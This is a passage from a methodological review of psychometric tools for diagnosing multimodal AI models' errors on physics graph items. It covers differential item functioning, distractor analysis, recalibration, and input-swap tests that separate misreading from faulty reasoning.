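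The data came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of text reasoning tasks. A small Phi model and a DeepSeek model answered 3,253 and 3,239 of the 5,761 items correctly, so they would score almost the same on a single ability scale. But Phi got 92% of the adjective-order questions right and DeepSeek 56%. On the geometric-shape questions, Phi got 22% and DeepSeek 56%. Each task has 250 items, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

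The map also improved predictions of withheld answers. In a sample of 100 models, Luo and colleagues first accounted for each model's strengths on particular tasks and correct answers. Adding the map then reduced the prediction loss from 0.354 to 0.332, with an improvement in all ten trials.

The map, like leftover correlations between items, shows which items the same models fail but not why. It also has three numbers to estimate for every item, which is a lot for 15 right-or-wrong results. With a pool that small, it is safer to group the items by their demands in advance and compare each model's scores across the groups.

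### Items that are harder for one group

Using student norms means assuming that an item works the same way for everyone of equal ability. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* reports large DIF between male and female students on eight of the test's 30 items, two of which favored female students.

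A DIF test has to compare students and models of similar ability, so a difference in average scores is not itself DIF. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of items on a 1,031-item Brazilian national exam, but that could simply mean that the models were stronger than the students.

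The Mantel–Haenszel method does this by sorting test-takers into bands by total score and comparing the two groups within each band. Here are invented results for one item:

| Total score | Students right | Students wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| Upper band | 80 | 20 | 6 | 4 |

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

> Odds ratio = Σ(students right × models wrong ÷ N) ÷ Σ(students wrong × models right ÷ N)

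N is the number of test-takers in the band. A ratio of 1 means no DIF. Here it is 2.67, so a student's odds of answering correctly are 2.67 times those of a model with a similar total score. A common rule counts DIF as large when the ratio is above about 1.9 and unlikely to be due to chance.

With 20 models, the result could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 7.6, and it would be wider if the calculation accounted for some models being related. Student samples can also be too small. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* reports that two of its three samples had too few women for an accurate DIF analysis.

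Logistic regression is an alternative that uses the total score directly instead of bands:

> log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every score. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with the score. Both methods normally test one item at a time. Liu, Suesse and colleagues (2024) extended Mantel–Haenszel to test several items together without assuming local independence, so their version suits items that share a graph.

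*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applied DIF analysis to six chatbots and human learners on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. It also included a negative control, a comparison in which no real difference should appear. For a graph test, the control could compare two random halves of the students. If the method flags many items in that comparison, there is little reason to trust the items it flags for models.

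### When the total score hides the problem

Matching by total score works only if the total measures ability fairly in both groups. Suppose that reading the graph makes every TUG-K item one unit harder for models. In the Rasch model, adding 1 to every difficulty has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the models' ability. A DIF test would then flag no items, and the models would look weaker overall. The test can only flag items that put models at a greater disadvantage than the rest of the test does.

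The usual remedy is to match models and students by their scores on anchor items, which are assumed to be equally hard for both groups. On a graph test, items that describe the graph in words would be good anchors, as long as students take them too. If models do as well as students on those items but worse on the ones that show the graph, they are probably misreading it.

A single score can also create DIF by mixing different skills. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Under its strictest threshold, the Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 13 of 398 items when it used one overall score, but only one item when it used separate scores for three kinds of item. Likewise, if a graph test mixes reading with reasoning, the method may flag an item only because two models with the same total score have different strengths.

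### Items that change with the language

Translation can also change how hard an item is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) showed this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by having the same set of about 100 language models answer each item in several languages. They were therefore comparing versions of the test, not groups of test-takers. As anchors, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages.

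On MGSM, a set of arithmetic word problems, 48% of the tested items were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English. The share was 32% on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the items that differed, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

Those percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors shifted, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%. The significance test also treats the models as independent, so it probably flags too many items. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Even so, the result shows that many items can shift while the overall order of difficulty stays fairly stable, as it did for GPT-4o on physics inventories.

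When students and models take a test in different languages, as in the relativity study, running the models in the students' language as well would separate the effect of language from other differences between students and models.

### Distractors and a readable figure

Inventory developers assume that test-takers can see the figure, and all 115 students Klein and colleagues tested on the TUG-K had normal or corrected vision. A model, by contrast, may choose a popular distractor because it misread the graph.

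Models may not tend to choose the same wrong answers as students, even on questions without a figure. Two 2025 studies tested this on language models, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

Säuberli and colleagues used 549 items from a US national assessment and 504 from English reading tests. They compared the probabilities a model gave to all four options with the shares of students who chose them. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be written as:

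> D = Σ hₖ ln(hₖ ÷ mₖ)

Here hₖ is the share of students who chose option k, mₖ is the model's probability for it, and D is zero when the two match exactly. The researchers first adjusted each model's confidence to fit the students' choices as closely as possible. They built a baseline that gave the correct answer the same probability on every item and split the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models beat this baseline significantly, and only on the easiest group of reading items.

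In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) used 3,202 questions from six subjects. Within each question, they correlated the model's probabilities for only the three distractors with students' choices. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 when the models chose among option letters. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the distractor students chose most often 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

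An invented example shows how one model can do well on these measures and badly on KL divergence:

| | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 40% | 55% | 4% | 1% |
| Baseline | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model ranks the distractors exactly as the students do, with a correlation of 0.89, and its answer is the distractor students choose most often. But its KL divergence is 0.37, compared with 0.05 for the baseline, because it gives C and D far too little probability. The two findings are therefore compatible, since models tend to favor the same distractors as students but in very different proportions.

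Neither result justifies using student norms to interpret a model's wrong answer. Even in the best case, about four in ten of the wrong answers in the study by Liu and colleagues were distractors other than the one students chose most often. On the relativity inventory, which has figures, GPT-5.2 matched the students even less often.

A variant of the DIF test can check for such differences. It uses only the wrong answers, matches students and models by total score, and compares how often each group chose each distractor. An item can be equally hard for both groups and still fail this check, for instance if the students' wrong answers are mostly B and the models' are mostly D.

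People and models may also differ in how much they need the figure. Uebayashi and colleagues had nine crowd workers answer 200 questions from each of three benchmarks with the image and text together, and with each alone. For each question, they calculated how much having both inputs raised the workers' accuracy above the average for one input. They then correlated this gain with M3IRT's cross-modal difficulty, its estimate of how far models need the image and text together:

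| Benchmark | Correlation | Crowd workers' accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 0.35 | 62% | 57% |
| MMMU | 0.08 | 41% | 52% |
| MathVista | −0.16 | 23% | 52% |

Uebayashi and colleagues conclude that models and people combine images and text differently. That may be right, but only the SEED-Bench result offers much evidence for it. On MathVista, the workers were 11 points less accurate with both the image and the text than with just one, which suggests that many were guessing or not trying. A fair test would need people who can solve the questions.

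### Guesses that favor certain answers

The three-parameter model gives each item one guessing rate for all test-takers. This simplification is tolerable for students, but models can be strongly biased toward particular answers.

In the data that Luo and colleagues analyzed, one task had 122 items with the correct answer "Yes" and 128 with "No". The model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Both scored close to 50%, as they would if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", so a single guessing rate per item can't describe both models.

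Comparing a model's accuracy across items whose correct answers have different labels can reveal a preference for certain labels, but removing that preference from the score afterward is harder. Luo and colleagues estimated each model's label preferences and excluded them from its score. This reduced the correlation between their ranking of 17 models and a ranking based on the full text of the options, without letters, from 0.98 to 0.88.

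It is therefore safer to shuffle the options before the test, moving the options themselves and not only their labels. When Luo and colleagues changed only the labels, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same label 19% of the time. Because the options stayed in place, this result can't distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for the content.

Shuffling doesn't make a misreading random, however, so a model's success rate on an item can still be below the guessing rate.

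### Tests that are too easy

The TUG-K was neither too easy nor too hard for Klein and colleagues' students. They averaged 59%, two of them got everything right, and 11% of the answers to even the easiest items were wrong. This left 1,217 wrong answers to analyze.

OpenAI's o3 gave about 30 wrong answers in ten runs of the same 26 items. A stronger model may give none. Its ability estimate then has no upper limit, because the probability of a perfect record keeps rising as ability rises:

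> ℓ(θ) = −Σ log(1 + exp[−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)])

Software usually avoids an infinite answer by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely. The reported ability then depends heavily on that assumption.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider a test obsolete when most models score above 90% on it, but not when only the top two or three score around 95%, because it can still separate weaker models. That is fair for ranking, but scores around 95% are already a problem for diagnosis because the strongest models leave too few errors to study.

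The remedy is to write harder items, and the writer has to decide what makes them harder. A crowded graph mainly tests reading, while an extra step in the solution mainly tests reasoning. If both change at once, the new errors will be as hard to interpret as the old ones.

### One attempt per student

A student usually takes an inventory once, or once before and once after a course. A second attempt soon afterward would partly measure memory. With only one attempt per student, we can't tell whether an IRT probability of 68% means that 68% of students with this ability know how to solve the item or that each of them would solve it on 68% of attempts.

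With a model, a researcher can rerun an item in new conversations to find out whether a 25% score means that the model reliably gets a quarter of the items right or that it has a 25% chance on each item. The first meaning often fits better. Google's Gemma 3-4b scored 25% on the optics test, and on every item it was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. If it had had a 25% chance on every item in every run, that would have happened on only about 6% of items.

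The standard error from an IRT model doesn't shrink just because a multimodal model repeats its answers, and researchers should report the variation between runs separately.

Retesting a model is mostly an advantage because it lets researchers compare input forms on the same items. The comparison is valid only if the model stays the same, so they should run all the forms close together on a fixed version.

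### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration means re-estimating the item properties from models' answers. It replaces the numbers in the formula but keeps the formula, the items and the pool of models. It can therefore correct difficulty and discrimination values that differ between students and models, and show which distractors models choose.

Recalibration can't make related models independent or split one ability into two. If every model answers an item correctly, the data can't determine its difficulty, because the item could be arbitrarily easy. Recalibration also doesn't remove differential item functioning (DIF) between model families or languages, and the new values may soon become outdated as developers replace their models.

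Recalibration can hide a misreading. On Q4 of the relativity inventory, most students answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 misread the drawing every time. By student norms, those errors are surprising and worth investigating. If most models in a pool misread the drawing, Q4 would be recalibrated as a hard item and the errors would look normal. Researchers should keep the student difficulties alongside the new ones, because an item that is easy for students but hard for models is a good place to start looking for misreadings.

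## Checking the diagnosis by changing the input

A chosen distractor, a written explanation or a fitted ability can only suggest why a multimodal model got an item wrong. To test that suggestion, a researcher has to change one stage of the task, reading or reasoning, while holding the other fixed, and see whether the answer changes. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) takes this approach with models that estimate measurements from a single photo. Because a wrong estimate doesn't reveal which step went wrong, the tests alter one source of evidence in the image at a time.

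Inferring the cause of a model's errors from its written reasoning can give a very different result from testing that cause by changing the input. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for perception errors in the written reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, on three sets of visual math problems. Haiku attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to perception. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B 436 geometry problems, once with the diagram and once with a written version in its place. Reasoning step by step, the model solved 72.5% from the diagrams and 75.9% from the text. If misreading had caused 87% of its errors with the diagrams and the text had removed all misreading, it should have solved about 96% from the text.

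The two teams used different problems and settings, and a long written description of a triangle can be harder to follow than a drawing. So this doesn't refute the 87%, but it is a good reason not to rely on a judge's reading of an explanation.

### Testing a single wrong answer

Suppose a model keeps choosing C, 2.0 m/s², on the example item, where the velocity rises from 2 m/s at 0 s to 8 m/s at 4 s. It may have read the starting velocity as zero or forgotten to subtract it. A researcher can run four versions of the item, each about 30 times in new conversations:

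1. The original item, unchanged.
2. The item with a correct description in place of the graph, leaving the slope for the model to work out.
3. The graph with a request for the readings alone, meaning the axis labels and the coordinates of both ends of the line.
4. The item with an altered graph that is easier to read but has the same physics, for instance with "2 m/s" printed beside the start of the line.

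The unchanged item provides the baseline. If the model already chooses A in 40% of runs, asking it once more will seem to fix the error 40% of the time, even if the change to the input has no effect.

The description and the request for readings together give four possible results:

| Reading of the start | Answer from the description | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | A | Misreading |
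| 2 m/s | C | Faulty reasoning |
| 0 m/s | C | Both |
| 2 m/s | A | Neither stage fails on its own |

If the model misread the start of the line, the value printed on the altered graph should move it to A. If it skipped the subtraction, it should still choose C. The label might also prompt the model to subtract, so a version that labels only the other end of the line is worth trying. Redrawing the line to start at 3 m/s would not distinguish the two errors, because reading the start as zero and skipping the subtraction would both still give 2.0 m/s².

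Asking the model for its readings also has a weakness, because a question about the start of the line directs the model to it. A correct reply shows what the model can read, which may differ from what it read while solving the problem.

### PARA

Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their method, PARA (perception and reasoning attribution), starts with the questions a model got wrong and uses two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as helpers.

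In the perception test, a helper describes the image without seeing the question. The original model then answers from the description alone, and again from the image and description together. If either answer is right, the error counts as recoverable through better perception. In the reasoning test, the original model describes the image, also without seeing the question, and the helper answers from that description. The error counts as recoverable through better reasoning if the helper is right and can also answer correctly from the image. The second condition excludes questions that are too hard for the helper.

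Yang and colleagues used 200 questions from each of their 17 benchmarks. This is how many errors each kind of help recovered on MathVista, where all four models had more to gain from better perception. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

| Model | Better perception | Better reasoning | Either one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24% | 9% | 7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15% | 6% | 3% | 82% |
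| Llama 4 Scout | 22% | 8% | 6% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 9% | 7% | 80% |

The "either one" column contains errors that either an exact description or stronger reasoning could correct, so they have no single cause. Suppose a model describes the line in the example item as starting "a little above zero", treats that as zero and chooses C. An exact description would lead it to A. A stronger reasoner could also reach A from the vague description, because the slope would then be slightly below 2.0 m/s², which rules out C.

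Errors in which the model both misread the figure and reasoned badly should mostly fall under "neither" rather than among these, since fixing one stage leaves the other broken. The "neither" column may also include errors on figures that the descriptions failed to capture. On MathVista, between 74% and 82% of a model's errors fall under "neither", so the comparison between perception and reasoning covers only a minority of them.

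The comparison also favors perception, which gets four attempts at each error (two helpers, each with and without the image), while reasoning gets two. If every new attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the help, four attempts would recover about 19% of errors and two would recover about 10%, which is close to the MathVista results. The attempts are not independent, so this doesn't show that the difference is due to chance. But a fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts and include some attempts without help.

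On ChartQA, the benchmark closest to graph questions, the results were more even. For the two Qwen models, each kind of help recovered about a third of the errors. Help with perception recovered more errors for Llama 4 Scout (23% against 13%) and Gemma 3 27B (46% against 35%).

### Seen but not used

The last row of the example item's table describes a model that reads the graph correctly when asked and solves the problem from a description, but answers incorrectly when given the graph. Ding and colleagues studied this kind of failure, in which a model reads the evidence but answers from prior expectation.

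The See, Think, Use protocol adds two probes to the ordinary question. In one, the model draws a box around every instance of the object the question asks about, which tests whether it can see them. In the other, it answers from text instead of the image, which tests its reasoning. The protocol uses the results to sort each answer into one of five outcomes.

The most striking results come from 332 counting questions about edited pictures, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B boxed the right number of objects for 29% of the questions and answered all of them correctly from a description, but it answered only 4% correctly from the image. The outcomes were:

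| Outcome | Answer from the image | Boxes | Answer from the text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Right | Right | Not needed | 2.1% |
| Right without seeing | Right | Wrong | Not needed | 2.1% |
| See error | Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | 69.3% |
| Think error | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0% |
| Seen, not used | Wrong | Right | Right | 26.5% |

The model answered everything correctly from text, so a test that only swaps the image for a description would classify every error as a perception failure. But in 28% of the wrong answers, the model had boxed the right number of objects. These are reasoning failures by definition, because the model had the right information and drew a wrong conclusion from it. Since the test and the definition give different classifications for these errors, it is better to report them as a third category.

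They also need a different remedy. Giving Qwen3-VL-8B a more detailed version of the image raised its accuracy from 4% to 8%, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 11%. Showing the model its own boxes before the question, with the detailed image, raised it to 30%. This only works when the boxes are right. InternVL3.5-8B rarely boxed the right number of objects, and showing it its own boxes didn't improve its accuracy.

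Two features of the setup limit these results. The description stated the count and mentioned that the picture had been edited, so the model only had to copy a number, and its perfect score is no evidence of good reasoning. The model also drew its boxes in response to a separate request, so it may have looked for the extra leg only when it had to draw a box around it.

Ding and colleagues directly measured whether Qwen3-VL-8B uses what it sees. They compared each edited picture with its original, selected the pairs for which the model drew different numbers of boxes, and checked whether its answer also changed. It changed for only 11% of those pairs, compared with 92% for ordinary photos from which someone had removed an object. Failure to use what was seen therefore seems to occur mainly when an image contradicts a strong expectation.

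Removing the image doesn't reveal this failure, because the picture itself can trigger the expectation. When Ding and colleagues replaced the edited pictures with a plain grey image, 95% of the model's answers changed. The model gave the familiar count, such as four legs for a pig, on 76% of the questions when it saw the picture, but on only 17% without it. The changed answers could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the model had been reading the count from the pictures. For graph items, the text-only form likewise can't rule out that a model is answering from what such graphs usually look like.

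Newer and larger models sometimes do the same. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes cases in which leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, notice a misspelled word in an image and then report the correct spelling when asked for the text. These selected examples don't show how often this happens. Models also make the opposite error. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that models asked what color a strawberry usually is often give the color in the image instead.

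Other researchers describe a similar third category. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls it a process failure when a model extracts the relevant evidence but gives an answer that doesn't follow from it. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 926 geometry problems, each paired with an equivalent text description and about seven questions on single facts in the diagram. They called it an integration error when a model passed both of these tests but failed the full problem. As training improved perception and reasoning, a growing share of the remaining errors fell into this category. They caution that the category includes every failure the other tests don't explain, so it may still contain misreadings that their questions missed.

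On a graph item, a model might by default treat every velocity line as starting at zero. It could still report 2 m/s when asked for the starting velocity, but divide 8 by 4 when asked for the acceleration. How often this happens with graphs is unclear.

### When text makes a model try harder

A description can also fix an error by changing how much a model reasons. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as pictures of that text. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% from text and 30.7% from pictures. When it first copied out the text from the pictures and then answered from its own copy in a separate run, it solved 94.8%, which suggests that misreading didn't cause most of its errors.

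The model's answers averaged 617 characters when it was given text and 32 when it was given pictures, so it was skipping the calculation. Training it on the solutions it wrote from text, without changing the part that processes images, raised its accuracy on pictures to 92.7%.

This undermines the simplest interpretation of a swap test, that an error must be a misreading if a description fixes it. It also affects estimates of a model's reading rate that divide its graph score by its description score. Here the estimate would be 0.33, although the model could evidently read almost all of the questions.

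The effect varies a lot. GPT-5.2 scored about 96% on GSM8K from both text and pictures, and some models did better with pictures on other tests. These results also come from pictures of text, so they may not apply to graphs. Still, it takes little effort to ask for step-by-step working in every input form and check that the answers are about equally long.

An even better check is to give the model its own reading back. If a correct description fixes the error on the example item, the researcher can replace the graph with the readings the model gave when asked for them alone. If the model still chooses C, its reading was at fault. If it switches to A, its reading was good enough, and the error arises when it has to work from the graph.

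### The physics dialogue study

*A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* reports one of the clearest successes from giving models correct information about a figure. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Claude had averaged 96% on 100 text-only questions. On 44 questions with images, they had scored between 64% and 89%, with 34 wrong answers in total.

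The researchers then took up each wrong answer in a three-step dialogue. The model described the figure, a researcher corrected anything it had misread, and the model solved the problem again. The corrections covered only visible features, such as the direction of a force arrow or the value of an intercept. This is how many errors the dialogue fixed:

| Type of error | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Visual | 17 of 17 |
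| Wrong assumption or physics concept | 4 of 9 |
| Mixed | 7 of 8 |
| All | 28 of 34 |

The researchers infer that the models already had the physics reasoning they needed but struggled to extract information from the images. For the 17 visual errors, this is largely convincing. The study had no control in which the models simply tried again, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If a second attempt succeeded half the time, the chance of 17 successes in a row would be about 1 in 131,000. Even with an 84% success rate, it would be about 5%.

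But the researchers had picked these 17 errors by reading the solutions and finding only a visual mistake in each. A perfect result therefore mostly confirms that they had labeled those errors correctly. The result of 28 out of 34 is a fairer measure of the models' reasoning in general. In the other six cases, the models still got the answer wrong after the researchers had corrected their reading of the figure.

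ChatGPT made six errors involving wrong assumptions or concepts. Four disappeared after a dialogue, which is puzzling because the dialogue was supposed to correct only the model's reading of the figure. Those four may have begun with a misreading that nobody noticed, or a second attempt may have been enough to fix them. A control in which the models described the figure and tried again without any correction would help to tell these explanations apart.

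The 96% on text questions supports the inference less strongly than it seems to. Those questions came from the chapters on motion and forces, while many of the image questions came from later chapters on rotation, equilibrium and waves. The text test also used Claude Opus 4.1, while the image test used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gap may come from harder physics or the different model. A better test would give the same model the same questions with a description in place of the figure, including those it had already answered correctly. The dialogue raised accuracy on the image questions to 95%, but the models were not retested on questions they had already answered correctly, so their accuracy could not fall.

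The researchers acknowledge that no second person checked the corrections for hints. Telling a model which way a force arrow points corrects its reading if the arrow is in the figure. If the figure shows only a block on a ramp, working out the direction of friction is part of the physics, so telling the model the direction would be a hint.

### When a description does too much or too little

The same problem affects graphs, because whether a statement gives away the inference depends on the question. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the task is to find real GDP in short-run equilibrium, which is where the demand and short-run supply curves cross. Qwen3-VL-4B misread the crossing point as 500. GPT-5.6 Luna described both curves as passing through (400, 600), and with that description Qwen3-VL-4B answered 400. This is a fair example of a misreading, since Qwen3-VL-4B was already trying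 to read the crossing point. If a model hadn't worked out that it needed the crossing point, the same description would have shown it which point to use.

Hiding the question from the helper reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a good helper tends to mention whatever usually matters in such a figure. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a further precaution with visual puzzles that require finding a rule linking several images. They had a model describe each image separately, so the descriptions couldn't reveal what the images had in common. Accuracy rose when models received these descriptions along with the images, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to better perception.

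That claim is too strong. They instructed the describing model to focus on features people notice, such as objects, colors and shapes, but deciding which features matter is part of finding the rule. Text can also make a model reason more, as it did for Qwen3-VL-8B on the arithmetic problems.

In some of their tests, Wang and colleagues had a strong model describe the input and a weaker model reason from the description. The pair did almost as well as the strong model alone, which they take as a sign that perception was the main difference between the two models. This is reasonable evidence, but the strong model's descriptions may have included some of the reasoning. PARA has the reverse problem when a strong reasoner fills gaps in a weak model's description, because the error then counts as recoverable through better reasoning even though it came from poor perception.

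Wang and colleagues also read the models' solutions and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, which favors perception because a model reads a puzzle before reasoning about it. If a model misreads half of all puzzles and, independently, reasons badly on half, it fails 75 out of 100. This rule labels 50 of those as perception failures and 25 as reasoning failures, although the model is equally bad at both.

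Descriptions can also leave out information the model needs. On the geometry problems that Ding and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 72.5% from the diagrams but only 60.3% from its own descriptions of them, reasoning step by step both times. It had been told to include every number and label in the figure. The model must have been using something in the diagrams that it didn't put into words, so an error that remains after the diagram is replaced with the model's own description may come from the description.

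Straight-line graphs largely avoid these problems if a researcher, instead of a helper model, writes the description from the values used to draw the graph. Curves are harder to describe because a list of points may be too sparse to show the slope, and a sentence saying where the curve is steepest may give away the answer.
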